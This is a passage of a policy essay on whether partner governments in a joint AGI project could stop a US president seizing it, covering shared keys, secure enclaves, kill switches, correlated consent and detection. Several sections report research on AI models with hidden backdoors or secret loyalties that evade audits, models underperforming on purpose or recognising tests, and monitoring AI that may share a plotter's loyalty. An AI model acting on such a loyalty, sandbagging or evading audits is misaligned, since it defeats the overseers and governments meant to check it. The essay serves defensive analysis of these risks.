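If the governments with 11 and 19 cooperate, they can see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step. One step back from 11 is 7, which is the secret. The other two pairs get the same answer. But a government that knows only its own 11 cannot work out the secret, because a line through that point could have started anywhere. It might have started at 5 and risen by 6 per step, or at 10 and risen by 1. Real systems do the calculation with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with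 too few pieces.

If the threshold is six governments out of nine, the line becomes the curve y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴ + fx⁵, where a is the secret. It takes six points to determine the curve. The secret would be the key that decrypts the weights rather than the weights themselves, because the weights are very large.

Shamir recommended the method for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which describes the project's members fairly well. He also warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. If six of the nine pieces are required, any six governments can unlock the weights and any four can block access.

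The keys would distribute power very differently from the votes. The United States would have one piece, the same as New Zealand, and six partners could unlock the weights without it. American negotiators might well ask for more pieces, which Shamir's method allows. In one of his examples, three pieces are enough and a company president receives three, so the president can act alone. If the United States received six pieces and six were enough, it could unlock the weights alone, and the safeguard would give the other partners no protection against it.

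### Why an unlocked model is hard to protect

The mathematics is sound, but it protects the weights only while they are encrypted, and a computer cannot normally run an encrypted model. In another of Shamir's examples, a machine combines the pieces of a key to sign a company cheque, then destroys its temporary copy of the key. An AGI that worked all day would need its weights decrypted all day. Once six governments had agreed to decrypt them, the weights would be on thousands of computers, about half of them in the United States, and a US president who sent troops to seize the computers there would not need any other government's piece of the key.

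The partners could make the computers request the key again every week. This would help against a plotter who kept using the original machines under the original rules, but not against one who could copy the unlocked weights between requests and run them somewhere else.

Special hardware is supposed to prevent such copying. Anthropic's paper on running AI models securely describes confidential computing as a way to protect data while a computer is using it. The computer processes the data inside a sealed part of the chip called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which also provides evidence that it is running the approved software. If this worked perfectly, the owner of the building that houses the chips could run a model without being able to read its weights.

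Recent research suggests that secure enclaves do not work well enough when the machine's owner is the adversary. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, November 2025) reported an attack that defeated the latest protections from all three main chipmakers. The attack required physical access to the machine, but Schneier pointed out that the hardware is supposed to withstand exactly that. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reported that a common design for protecting models on other people's machines also failed.

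Most customers of a large cloud company need not worry about this. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that the security of the hardware depends entirely on the data centre keeping unauthorised people out, which large companies do well. But in a seizure by the host government, the partners would need to keep out the people who control access to the data centre.

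A joint project could afford tougher hardware than the chips in these attacks, perhaps with enclosures that erase the weights if anyone opens them. But a host government could bring in its national laboratories, take as long as it liked, and start studying the hardware lawfully years before any seizure. Better hardware might delay theft of the weights, and even a few weeks could be valuable, but the partners could not count on the hardware to prevent it.

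The member countries could run the most capable model only in data centres outside the United States and let Americans use it remotely. A president would then have no unlocked weights to seize at home. But the host country would have the physical advantage the plan was meant to deny Washington. It would probably be weaker than the United States, which might make it less dangerous to the other members but also less able to protect the data centres. It is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to this while paying for more than half of the project.

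### The precedent of the dual-key missiles

Britain and the United States had a similar problem of shared control with nuclear weapons. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States supplied 60 Thor missiles for bases in England, where they remained until 1963. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reports that the Royal Air Force operated the missiles while American officers kept custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either country could physically prevent a nuclear strike with the missiles.

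The British veto was stronger, because British crews did nearly all the work and only one American took part in each launch. Twigge and Scott find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden it. They are less sure that the American veto would have held. The missiles never had the coded locks that the United States developed for its nuclear weapons, and Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed one in a crisis.

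In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile when he leaned on the American keyhole. The manufacturer and the US Air Force quickly corrected the fault. Another British launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", though apparently so that others could fix the weaknesses.

At the American sites in MacAskill's project, the United States would be in Britain's position, with its own staff around the machines, and the partners would be in the position of the lone American officer. The partners could improve their chances by stationing more people there, but a few dozen foreign engineers could not hold a data centre against soldiers.

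The Thor agreement also shows how a need for speed can weaken a safeguard. The original plan was to store the warheads separately from the missiles until a crisis. Getting the missiles ready would have taken 57 hours if all the warheads were at one central base, or 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already fitted. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently. The American secretary of state was warned that the only real American control would then be possession of one firing key.

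Locking an AGI's weights, like keeping warheads in storage, makes them safer but slower to use. The pressure to keep an AGI unlocked would probably be much greater than the pressure to keep warheads ready, because a missile can deter without being launched, while an AGI must be running to earn money or do research. The partners might agree to unlock the weights for a month of testing but then leave them unlocked for three years.

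Missiles were also easier to control with keys than an AI model would be, because a launch was a single, easily recognised act and each one needed fresh consent. A key that unlocks a model allows everything the model can do, from designing medicines to planning a coup.

A formal right to consent also does not guarantee practical control in an emergency. Sir Kenneth Cross commanded Britain's nuclear bombers and Thor missiles during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He later said that he had been unable to reach either the Air Ministry in London or the American Strategic Air Command, though one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact with both. The British and American governments had agreed to decide jointly on any missile launch, but if Cross was right, the commander of the missiles could not reach either of them.

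### What partners could do after a seizure of the American sites

If a president took over the American data centres, the kill switches would be the fastest response. MacAskill does not specify whether a switch would cut the power or destroy the chips, or whether one government could use it alone. If the switch only cut the power, whoever held the building could restore it. If it destroyed the chips, one government's mistake might wreck equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In either case, the president's engineers would have had years to study the switches at the American sites and could disconnect them before the soldiers arrived.

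MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept shared switches. He mentions an alternative from Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time. This is easier to enforce because each founder would only need control of its own chips. Whether it would work depends on where the chips are. The Dutch government could probably destroy its chips in Rotterdam, but it might not be able to destroy those it owned in Texas.

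The partners could certainly switch off the half of the data centres that were in their own countries. The shutdown would take effect within minutes of a decision, although reaching the decision could take much longer. It would set a plotter back but probably not stop one. Even on the lowest estimate from Davidson and colleagues, the remaining half of the AI workforce could do the work of 2.5 million people. A president with the unlocked weights could also take over American commercial data centres and replace much of what the partners had switched off.

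Switching everything off could make the partners' position worse, since the president would then have the only working AGI. They might do better to cut off American users and keep their own machines running for defence. To do this, they would need working, unlocked copies of the model at their own sites. They would also need enough confidence in the model to rely on it, since a model secretly loyal to the president could give them dangerous advice on how to resist.

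The partners could also refuse to supply chips and the equipment for making them. MacAskill lists this among the threats that might persuade the United States to join the project, along with banning imports of American AI products and barring the partners' citizens from working for American projects. Most of these measures would be slow responses to a seizure.

A ban on chip exports could stop new deliveries within days, but the chips already in the United States would keep working for years. The ban would start to matter over the following months, and only if the plotter needed more computing power than the country already had. It would also depend on Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes chips that the United States cannot yet replace. Taiwan would not be a founding member, and it might be reluctant to defy Washington while it depended on American protection against China.

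The Netherlands could act more independently, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are equally hard to replace. They use extreme ultraviolet light to print the patterns on advanced chips. But a ban on new machines would mainly affect factories that had not opened yet, so it might take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips. Refusing spare parts and maintenance for existing machines would work sooner, probably within months, but still too late to interrupt a coup that took days.

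Other measures would be faster but weaker or much more dangerous. Partner governments could call their scientists home within days, but this would matter less if AI was already doing most of the research. Import bans would cost American companies money over months or years. MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres as threats that some countries might make against an American project. These could have an effect within hours, but they would target a country with nuclear weapons and, by then, the best AI.

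Chip supply is therefore more useful for preventing a seizure than for reversing one. Forethought's history of Intelsat points out that the United States might stop depending on its allies once it had its own chip industry or enough chips to develop AGI. A president who waited until AGI was working before attempting a seizure would already have enough chips.

The joint project could speed up the partners' loss of leverage over the United States. MacAskill expects the project to attract the United States partly through guaranteed supplies of advanced chips, perhaps with a promise that nobody else can buy the best ones. Each delivery to an American site would reduce the partners' power to object later. They could slow this by sending chips in instalments, each conditional on American compliance with the treaty, or by placing more than half of the new chips abroad. Either would make the project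 less attractive to the United States, which could then build AGI without the partners.

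## Whether several governments would refuse the same seizure

Votes, keys and switches offer no protection if the partner governments agree to the seizure. A president who needed the consent of five partners might ask for it, perhaps calling the plan an emergency measure. If all five agreed, the president would be able to seize power even with every safeguard in MacAskill's design working as intended.

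### Why MacAskill expects partners to refuse

MacAskill argues in his design note that each country will fear the others and so demand checks, and that the median democratic leader is unlikely to want authoritarian rule. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he also said he thinks any one democracy has "a reasonable chance" of turning authoritarian while superintelligence is being built, but that even five are unlikely to all do so (summarized in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin, 2026).

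In the interview, MacAskill concludes that if one member became authoritarian, the others would still be democratic and would still have power after superintelligence arrived. He also thinks each member would be less likely to become authoritarian in the first place, because the members would write the AI's constitution together. This document sets out how the AI should behave, and all the members would want the AI to refuse to help anyone stage a coup in a member country.

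The members are unlikely to all become authoritarian, but that is not enough to show that they would block a seizure of power. Under MacAskill's plan, five partners can approve a major decision, so a president could succeed even if three healthy democracies objected. A democratic government might approve because it believes the emergency is real or fears losing American military protection. Even an authoritarian partner might refuse, because its leader does not want to take orders from Washington.

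Member governments' fear of one another is probably most useful while they are negotiating the treaty, before they depend on the project. But each government mainly fears what other countries might do to its own. The Dutch government might insist that the AI never be used against the Netherlands, but care much less about how a US president uses it inside the United States.

The argument about the median leader is stronger. If each of nine leaders independently had a 20% chance of wanting authoritarian rule, the chance that at least five of them did, and therefore that the median leader did, would be about 2%. But the United States would have a majority of the votes, so the American president would make ordinary decisions regardless of what the median leader wanted.

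### What the opinion survey can show

MacAskill also cites a survey in his note on world government for Forethought. He writes that 64% of respondents across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a joint project. He uses these figures to argue for a coalition of democracies rather than a project open to every country. The figures bear on how attached the members' citizens are to democracy, though he does not present them as evidence that partners would refuse a coup.

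Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) describes the survey. In spring 2023, Pew questioned 3,576 adults in the United States and 27,285 in the other 23 countries. It counted people as supporting authoritarian rule if they approved of military rule, a strong leader who decides without interference from parliament or the courts, or both. Support ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India.

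Pew's median for the 24 countries is 31%, less than half of MacAskill's 64%. A simple average could not reach 64% either, because half of the countries are at or below roughly 31% and none is above 85%, which limits the average to about 58%. MacAskill's figure must give some countries more weight, presumably the most populous ones, such as India and Indonesia, where support was 77%. The large gap he reports between likely members and the whole sample is therefore due in large part to a few very populous countries.

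A sizable minority of people in the likely member countries also supports authoritarian rule. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports that at least a quarter of people in Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States thought rule by a strong leader would be good. VOA gives the American figures as 26% for a strong leader and 15% for military rule, the same as the medians for all 24 countries surveyed. Pew did not survey New Zealand, the remaining founder in MacAskill's plan.

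None of this shows how likely a partner government would be to consent to a seizure. Pew asked people how their own country should be governed, whereas a few leaders would decide whether to go along with a seizure by an American president. People can also approve of a strong leader in a survey without wanting to abolish democracy. When Pew asked an open question about what would improve democracy, no more than 1% of people in any country suggested replacing it with a nondemocratic system. Still, the survey suggests that a leader who went along with a seizure could find some supporters at home.

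### Why a shared crisis matters more than the number of partners

MacAskill gives a simple model in a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a forum version of the same note. He assumes each democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would have to cooperate, the chance that all of them would try is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. With five leaders, it is 0.03%.

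The formula gives the chance that a particular group of leaders all agree. A president who needs any five of eight partners has 56 possible groups, so the chance of getting five is higher. If each partner independently has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least five agree is about 1%, which would still be excellent protection.

But governments may not decide independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis that affects all the partners, such as a war or a huge cyberattack, and that each government has an 80% chance of agreeing to the seizure in that crisis. To keep each government's average chance at 20%, its chance of agreeing when there is no crisis must be 13.3%. At least five of the eight then agree 94% of the time in a crisis and 0.17% of the time otherwise. The overall chance of approval is 0.1 × 94% + 0.9 × 0.17%, or about 9.6%. That is about nine times the chance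 if the governments decided independently, even though each is no more willing on average.

The table gives the same calculation for a larger project and for a unanimity rule.

| Partners that must agree | Chance if they decide independently | Chance with a possible shared crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 of 16 | 0.02% | 9.7% |
| 8 of 8 | 0.0003% | 1.7% |

Doubling the number of partners makes approval about forty times less likely if they decide independently, but it gives no protection against the crisis, which affects the new partners too. However many similar partners join, the total chance of approval stays close to 10%, the chance of the crisis. Requiring unanimity helps much more, but it would let any one partner block every major decision.

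Partners that react differently to the same events would also help. If each partner's chance of going along in a crisis were 50% instead of 80%, and its overall average stayed at 20%, the chance of approval by five of the eight would fall from 9.6% to about 4%. Such partners would need their own sources of information and less reason to fear Washington.

MacAskill's founders do not fit this description well. The Five Eyes countries share intelligence, so the same false report could mislead all of them. Germany, Japan and South Korea host American troops and depend on American protection. If every government also took advice from the project's AI, a single flaw in it could mislead them all.

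These probabilities are invented. A shared shock could also work against the plotter. If a president sent troops into Congress on live television, all eight partners might refuse together. Correlation helps the plotter in the example because fewer than two of the eight partners would agree on average, and bringing in the five he needs takes an unusual event.

Adding members also makes it more likely that at least one leader wants authoritarian rule. If each of nine leaders independently has a 20% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. One such leader could not win a vote that needs six governments, but could do a lot of damage if every member had its own unlocked copy of the model.

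### Whether democracies weaken together

Recent history suggests that democracies do not rise and fall independently. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, tracks democracy around the world using ratings from thousands of experts. It found that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18 over the same period.

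The changes in freedom of expression are even more lopsided. Between 1990 and 2000, it improved substantially in 52 countries and worsened in five. Between 2015 and 2025, it improved in 11 and worsened in 44. Such a reversal would be unlikely if each country's politics were independent of the others'.

The decline now includes at least two of the proposed founders. For the first time in over 50 years, Nord and colleagues do not classify the United States as a liberal democracy. They call it an electoral democracy, which has free elections but weaker checks on the government. By their measure, Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century, while elections held steady. They also added Britain to the list of declining countries. Six of the ten new countries on the list are in Europe and North America, according to the V-Dem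 Institute. Australia, Japan and New Zealand remain liberal democracies.

Other organisations also describe a long decline in democracy. Re: Russia (2026) reports that Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, dates the decline back 20 years. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How to halt democracy erosion* counts only 63 democracies among 137 developing and transformation countries, but notes that voters in Brazil and Poland have turned back authoritarian trends. A partner country could recover in the same way, though probably not in time to change a vote taken during a crisis.

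This is fairly good evidence against treating the partners as independent, but it is weak evidence of how closely their decisions would match. Countries can become less democratic in the same years for unrelated reasons, and experts in different countries may have become more pessimistic at the same time. The declines also took years, whereas partners might have to answer a president within days. Britain can become somewhat less democratic and still be very unlikely to approve an American coup.

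Shared politics could cause several governments to fail at once. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader who replied to MacAskill and Hadshar, pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. Once a joint project controlled AGI, voters might choose their national governments partly to control the project, and allied parties could campaign across all the member countries. The same movement might then win in Washington, London and Berlin within a few years. Dukakis recommended designing institutions to withstand many simultaneous failures, especially correlated ones.

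### Whether the members' leaders could gain power together

MacAskill worries about leaders who want to be autocrats, but leaders without that ambition could also use a joint project to escape control by their own parliaments. Presidents and ministers usually conduct foreign policy, so the people on the project's board would probably answer to them. Suppose the nine governments agree that each may use the AI for "national security" at home and keep the details secret. Each government could then use it to find legal ways around parliament, predict which legislators will rebel and monitor protesters. A government with a large enough share of the project's profits might also no longer need parliament to approve new taxes, which would weaken one of parliament's oldest means of control.

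Fear of the other members would do little to prevent this, because every leader would gain and none would have to betray a partner. Their decisions might be almost perfectly correlated. Governments do not need AGI to weaken their legislatures. Nord and colleagues found that legislatures' power to constrain the executive had declined in 21 countries over the past decade and grown in only four.

Wiblin put a broader version of this worry to MacAskill. Some people had called his plan dystopian because a US-led project would eliminate its competitors, which seemed ideal for a power grab. MacAskill agreed there was "a huge tension" and called this the main worry about a multilateral project. Another reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's post, damc4, argued that democratic governments have never been tested when elected officials could seize so much power so quickly.

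Elections would make collusion harder. All nine founders normally hold national elections at least every five years, so a secret bargain would have to survive several changes of government. A new prime minister might expose it, or might find the powers it gave them useful and keep quiet. The leaders could also use the AI to help each other stay in office.

Countries outside the project would have even less protection, because their citizens could not vote out any of its leaders. A government could respect its own parliament and still join the other members in using AGI to dictate terms to Nigeria or Brazil, perhaps with its voters' approval. MacAskill admits that his small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He accepts this because he thinks a more inclusive plan may be impossible, and that moving from one ruler to a coalition of democracies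 matters much more than moving from that coalition to the whole world.

His notes contain several provisions that could limit collusion. Because the founding treaty would be temporary, parliaments and other countries would get another chance to object when the members renegotiated it. But the same governments would be negotiating, and by then they might have AGI. The draft does not specify what happens if they fail to agree. Automatically shutting down the project would put more pressure on them to agree than automatically extending its old rules.

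Countries that stay outside the project but follow its rules would receive shares in it, half split equally among countries and half by population. Members would also promise them a fair share of newly valuable resources, and pledge not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people at home. MacAskill hopes these terms would give other countries less reason to steal the model or attack the data centres. The ban on persecution could also protect members' own citizens. But the members would decide who was following the rules and whether to enforce the promises, so leaders who broke a promise might be judging their own conduct.

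Rules built into the AI could be more useful, because governments would agree on them before a crisis. A leader who does not yet know who would benefit from a coup has good reason to support a general ban on the AI helping with one. If the AI then refused to help a president seize power, the partner governments would not each need the courage to refuse.

MacAskill's ban on AI loyalty to a single person or country would not prevent collusion between governments. An AI that obeyed nine governments jointly would comply with the ban, even if those governments used the AI against their own parliaments. A better rule would also forbid the AI from helping any official defy a court, cancel an election or spy on legislators. But in his note on world government, MacAskill writes that the most obvious arrangement would give the project's board the final say when the AI's constitution is unclear or needs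 changing. Unless parliaments or courts also had to approve such changes, the governments' leaders could agree to remove the rule.

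## Covertness: whether partner governments would recognise a seizure

Partner governments can refuse to go along with a seizure of power only if they know one is under way. A plotter could keep them from knowing by hiding how capable the project's AI is, whom it is loyal to, or what people use it for. Hiding one of these might be enough. For example, partners might know exactly how capable a model is and correctly believe that it has no secret loyalty, but not know that the president's staff are using it to plan the arrest of judges.

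### How capable the AI is

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that no rule required AI companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally, though some had promised to share such information. Companies were already using new models for months before releasing them. That delay would matter much more once AI did most AI research. Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over that research. GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, came three years before ChatGPT.

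American states have since begun to pass disclosure laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments they make of that use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

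A partner government would learn little through either law about a model that a plotter wanted to hide. A safety framework describes a company's procedures, not its newest models. California's summaries go to a state office, and the law defines catastrophic risk by mass casualties or more than a billion dollars of damage from a single incident, so an AI that was very good at political strategy might never appear in them.

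The most capable AI models are held inside the companies that build them. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' disclosures about how they use AI in their own research are voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own measures. The reports that accompany new models do not fill this gap, because each covers an individual model at its public release.

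Members of a joint project would know more than the public does. They would host half the data centres and could count the chips, measure the electricity and time the training runs. A sudden jump in the quality of the project's products would be another clue. But chips and electricity show how much computing went into a model, not how good it is, and a software breakthrough could make a model far better without any new chips.

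Partners would have to test the model to learn how capable it is, and a model can do badly on purpose. Davidson and colleagues note that people with a secretly loyal model could tell it to underperform. Even without such an order, models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour, as Pistillo and colleagues report. Partners with an accurate record of every chip could therefore still badly misjudge what the AI can do.

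### Whom the AI is loyal to

Partners would probably notice an open or clumsy loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think broad political bias is fairly easy to detect because it shows up whenever someone asks about the subject. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, mention a similar case in which a leading public model regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

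A loyalty that appears only in particular circumstances is much harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers, models that sort things into categories. It proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret signal, that no practical number of queries will reveal. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) then showed that hidden behaviour in language models could survive safety training, and that training meant to remove it could hide it instead. Researchers later detected such models by examining their internal activity, but it is not clear that this would work on a model trained to deceive researchers.

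Neither study involved loyalty to a person. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to encourage users, in narrow circumstances, to commit extreme acts that would help one politician. The models did so about 70% of the time in those circumstances and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty by questioning, with thirty attempts at each. Questions that did not name the politician never worked, even when they drew on knowledge of what triggered the loyalty. When the questioner knew which politician to ask about, direct questions worked in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models.

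Even these low rates are useful to partner governments, because an auditor needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, thirty attempts will expose the loyalty about 96% of the time. A loyalty that could help with a coup also has few plausible beneficiaries, so auditors could repeat the questions for the president, the project's director and a few dozen executives and generals. But for one of the models, none of the five methods revealed the loyalty, even when the questioner knew the politician's identity, and an AGI might hide a loyalty much better than these small models did. Reviewing the training data worked better than questioning, though partners would need access to the data.

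Looking inside the model may lead to better methods. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyal model must represent its master differently from everyone else, so researchers could search for that difference instead of for anything unusual. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as open questions whether such methods can find a loyalty and whether anyone can then remove it.

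These experiments also provide little evidence about the kind of loyalty a coup would probably need. The AI would have to judge for itself how to help its master in situations nobody had planned for. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence and independence for this but may soon acquire them. They consider all the main defences underdeveloped.

### Why the first outside test may come too late

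Suppose the director of a joint project makes one internal model secretly loyal, and the loyalty passes to a second model and then a third. The partner governments do not test any of these models until the third, which is the first that the project wants to deploy. By then, the AI that prepared its training data, ran its safety tests and wrote the report for the partners may have the same loyalty. An army that buys weapons designed by the third model will run its own checks even later.

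Davidson and colleagues expect the first step to be the hardest for the plotter, because other AI systems might notice and oppose it. After that, loyal AI would do the work. Human researchers could still notice something wrong, but they are handing more of the work to AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" here means that AI does most of a task from a general request while people supervise. Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a similar process starting by accident, with an AI that has bad goals of its own shaping its successors.

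If the project were far ahead of everyone else, it might be the only body able to find a secret loyalty in its AI, because it would know much more than outsiders about how to hide and detect such loyalties. But Davidson and colleagues think it could not audit itself reliably, since the AI it used for testing might share the loyalty. Standard tests already fail sometimes. Pistillo and colleagues report that such tests recently could not distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

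Davidson suggested separate teams, but they could check each other only if they did not all build on the same earlier model. The director could also interfere with the checks. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

### What people use the AI for

A model can be as capable and loyal as its makers say and still help with a coup if nobody else knows what its users ask it to do. Even the supplier may not know. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covered reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The American targeting system, Palantir's Maven, reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the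 time. Palantir says no evidence shows that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The strike had nothing to do with a coup. But if the head of the company that made the model still did not know months after a strike that had drawn worldwide attention, a partner government would have little chance of learning about a quiet use that nobody was asking about.

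Partners could more easily see who had access and how much computing power each group used. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to report both, as well as what the AI is for. They also want projects to give trusted outsiders the details of sensitive work. If twelve people in the president's office were using a tenth of the project's computing power, partners could demand an explanation.

The explanation would be hard to check, because preparation for a coup can look like ordinary work. An official who asks for a list of flaws in the army's software may want to fix them or exploit them. Lobbyists routinely research which legislators might change their votes and what those legislators care about. Davidson and colleagues expect some misuse to become visible only when someone puts together requests from many sessions.

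Few people are available to review records of AI activity. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 of these records each week, and people review about 50 of them. Partner governments would therefore need AI to read most of the project's records. If that AI came from the project, it might be loyal to the person they were investigating.

Davidson and colleagues suggest training AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Partner governments could receive those alerts. This might well stop an army officer who had no control over how the project trained its models. It would be much less useful against the project's director, who might be able to train the models not to send alerts, or against a president who split the plan into requests that each looked harmless.

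### Seizures in plain sight

Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a president can carry out an executive coup openly by claiming a legitimate reason for each step. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it give priority to presidential directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it. Partner governments could follow these events in the news and still disagree about whether they amounted to a coup.

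An executive coup also has no obvious starting point. Davidson said observers might agree near the end of the process that one had happened, which would be too late for partners to stop it. An emergency makes a coup harder to recognise, because democracies sometimes need to restrict movement, use troops at home or act before the legislature can vote.

Governments can avoid calling something a coup even when the facts are clear. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, American law required the United States to cut off most aid to any government whose elected leader had been deposed in a military coup. The Obama administration decided that the law did not oblige it to say whether a coup had occurred. Partners that depended on American protection would have a stronger reason to avoid saying whether a coup had occurred in the United States.

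For open seizures, partners need an agreed test of what counts as a seizure more than better detection. They should write it before the project begins, as with rules for the AI itself. African governments agreed on such a test in the Lomé Declaration of 2000, which lists unconstitutional changes of government, including military coups and an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free election. The African Union has since suspended many members after military coups, but it has rarely acted against presidents who prolonged their rule by changing the constitution. A joint project's test could also miss executive coups if it were written mainly for sudden coups.

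The table lists some acts that a treaty could treat as tripwires, any one of which would automatically start a review. The first three concern ordinary politics, and the other four adapt rules that Davidson and colleagues propose for the use of AI.

| Possible tripwire | Could partners see it? | What might set it off wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A leader postpones a national election without the legislature's approval. | Yes | A disaster strikes days before the vote. |
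| The government defies a final ruling of the highest court. | Usually | The two sides honestly disagree about what the ruling requires. |
| The government stops the legislature from meeting or arrests several of its members. | Yes | The members have committed ordinary crimes. |
| The armed forces use autonomous weapons against the country's own citizens. | Usually, but only afterwards | The weapons stop a terrorist attack. |
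| Officials tell government AI to put a leader's orders above the law. | Only with access to its instructions | The law is unclear, and the AI needs some rule to follow. |
| One person gains control of enough military AI to stage a coup. | Only with access to military command systems | A commander takes temporary control during an invasion. |
| A ruling party uses government AI for its own advantage. | Rarely | A public information campaign happens to help the party. |

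The wording of the rule on postponing elections would matter a great deal. Britain was due to hold a general election by 1940 but did not do so until 1945. A rule against any postponement would have treated this as a seizure, even though Parliament approved the delay year by year. The rule in the table would have allowed it, but would also allow a delay approved by a legislature that the president had filled with loyalists, so the treaty might also require support from opposition members.

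Davidson and colleagues face a similar problem in writing rules for AI. A committee that interprets the rules could gain too much power, but without one, someone may find a loophole in the text. Their firmest advice is to work through an enormous number of strange cases in advance. Partner governments could do the same by applying a draft test to hundreds of past emergencies and coups, then rewriting the tripwires that misclassified them.

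A patient leader might stay just short of every tripwire. The treaty could therefore also count lesser signs, such as the dismissal of an election official or the renewal of emergency powers, and begin a review when several occurred within a year. It could also put the burden of proof on the government under review. For example, that country's permission to use the most capable model could lapse after a short period unless six other founders voted to renew it. Partners that wanted to avoid a confrontation could then protect themselves by not voting for renewal.

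The United States might refuse to let foreign governments judge its elections and courts. It would probably find it easier to accept a test that kept the last four tripwires but applied them only to AI that the project had built. However, a president who used other AI, or simply ignored the courts, would not trigger this test. Partners would also need to see instructions and command systems that armed forces normally keep secret.

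### Keeping copies for later tests

A hidden loyalty leaves evidence in the model weights. To stop plotters from destroying that evidence, Davidson suggested on AXRP that every developer deposit a copy of its weights in a secure place the developer doesn't control. If investigators missed the loyalty at first, they could test the copy again years later with better methods.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, pointed out that a developer might deposit one model and run another. Davidson suggested comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the weights would change the hash. If the chips regularly calculated the hash of the model they were running, inspectors could check that it matched the hash of the deposited copy. The inspectors would have to trust the chips to report the right hash, which is risky if the plotter controls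 the building.

In a joint project, the partner countries would be good places to keep the copies, because a president could seize any that were in the United States. The project would need to deposit every important internal model, since a loyalty might begin several generations before the first public release. It should also keep the training data, given what Lamerton and Roger found. Because the copies would be dangerous to store, the founders could encrypt them and allow tests only at a sealed site, so that a test did not give any one country a working AGI.

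The risk of discovery several years later could still deter a plotter, because a secret loyalty is useful only if it stays secret until loyal AI is in place in the army or the government. Suppose improving tests have a 20% chance each year of exposing it. Over five years, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An executive with a comfortable life might not take that risk. The odds would also be hard to estimate, since nobody knows what tests will exist in five years. Davidson suspects that for most of an intelligence explosion, even a very capable AI adviser would have to warn a plotter that they might get caught.

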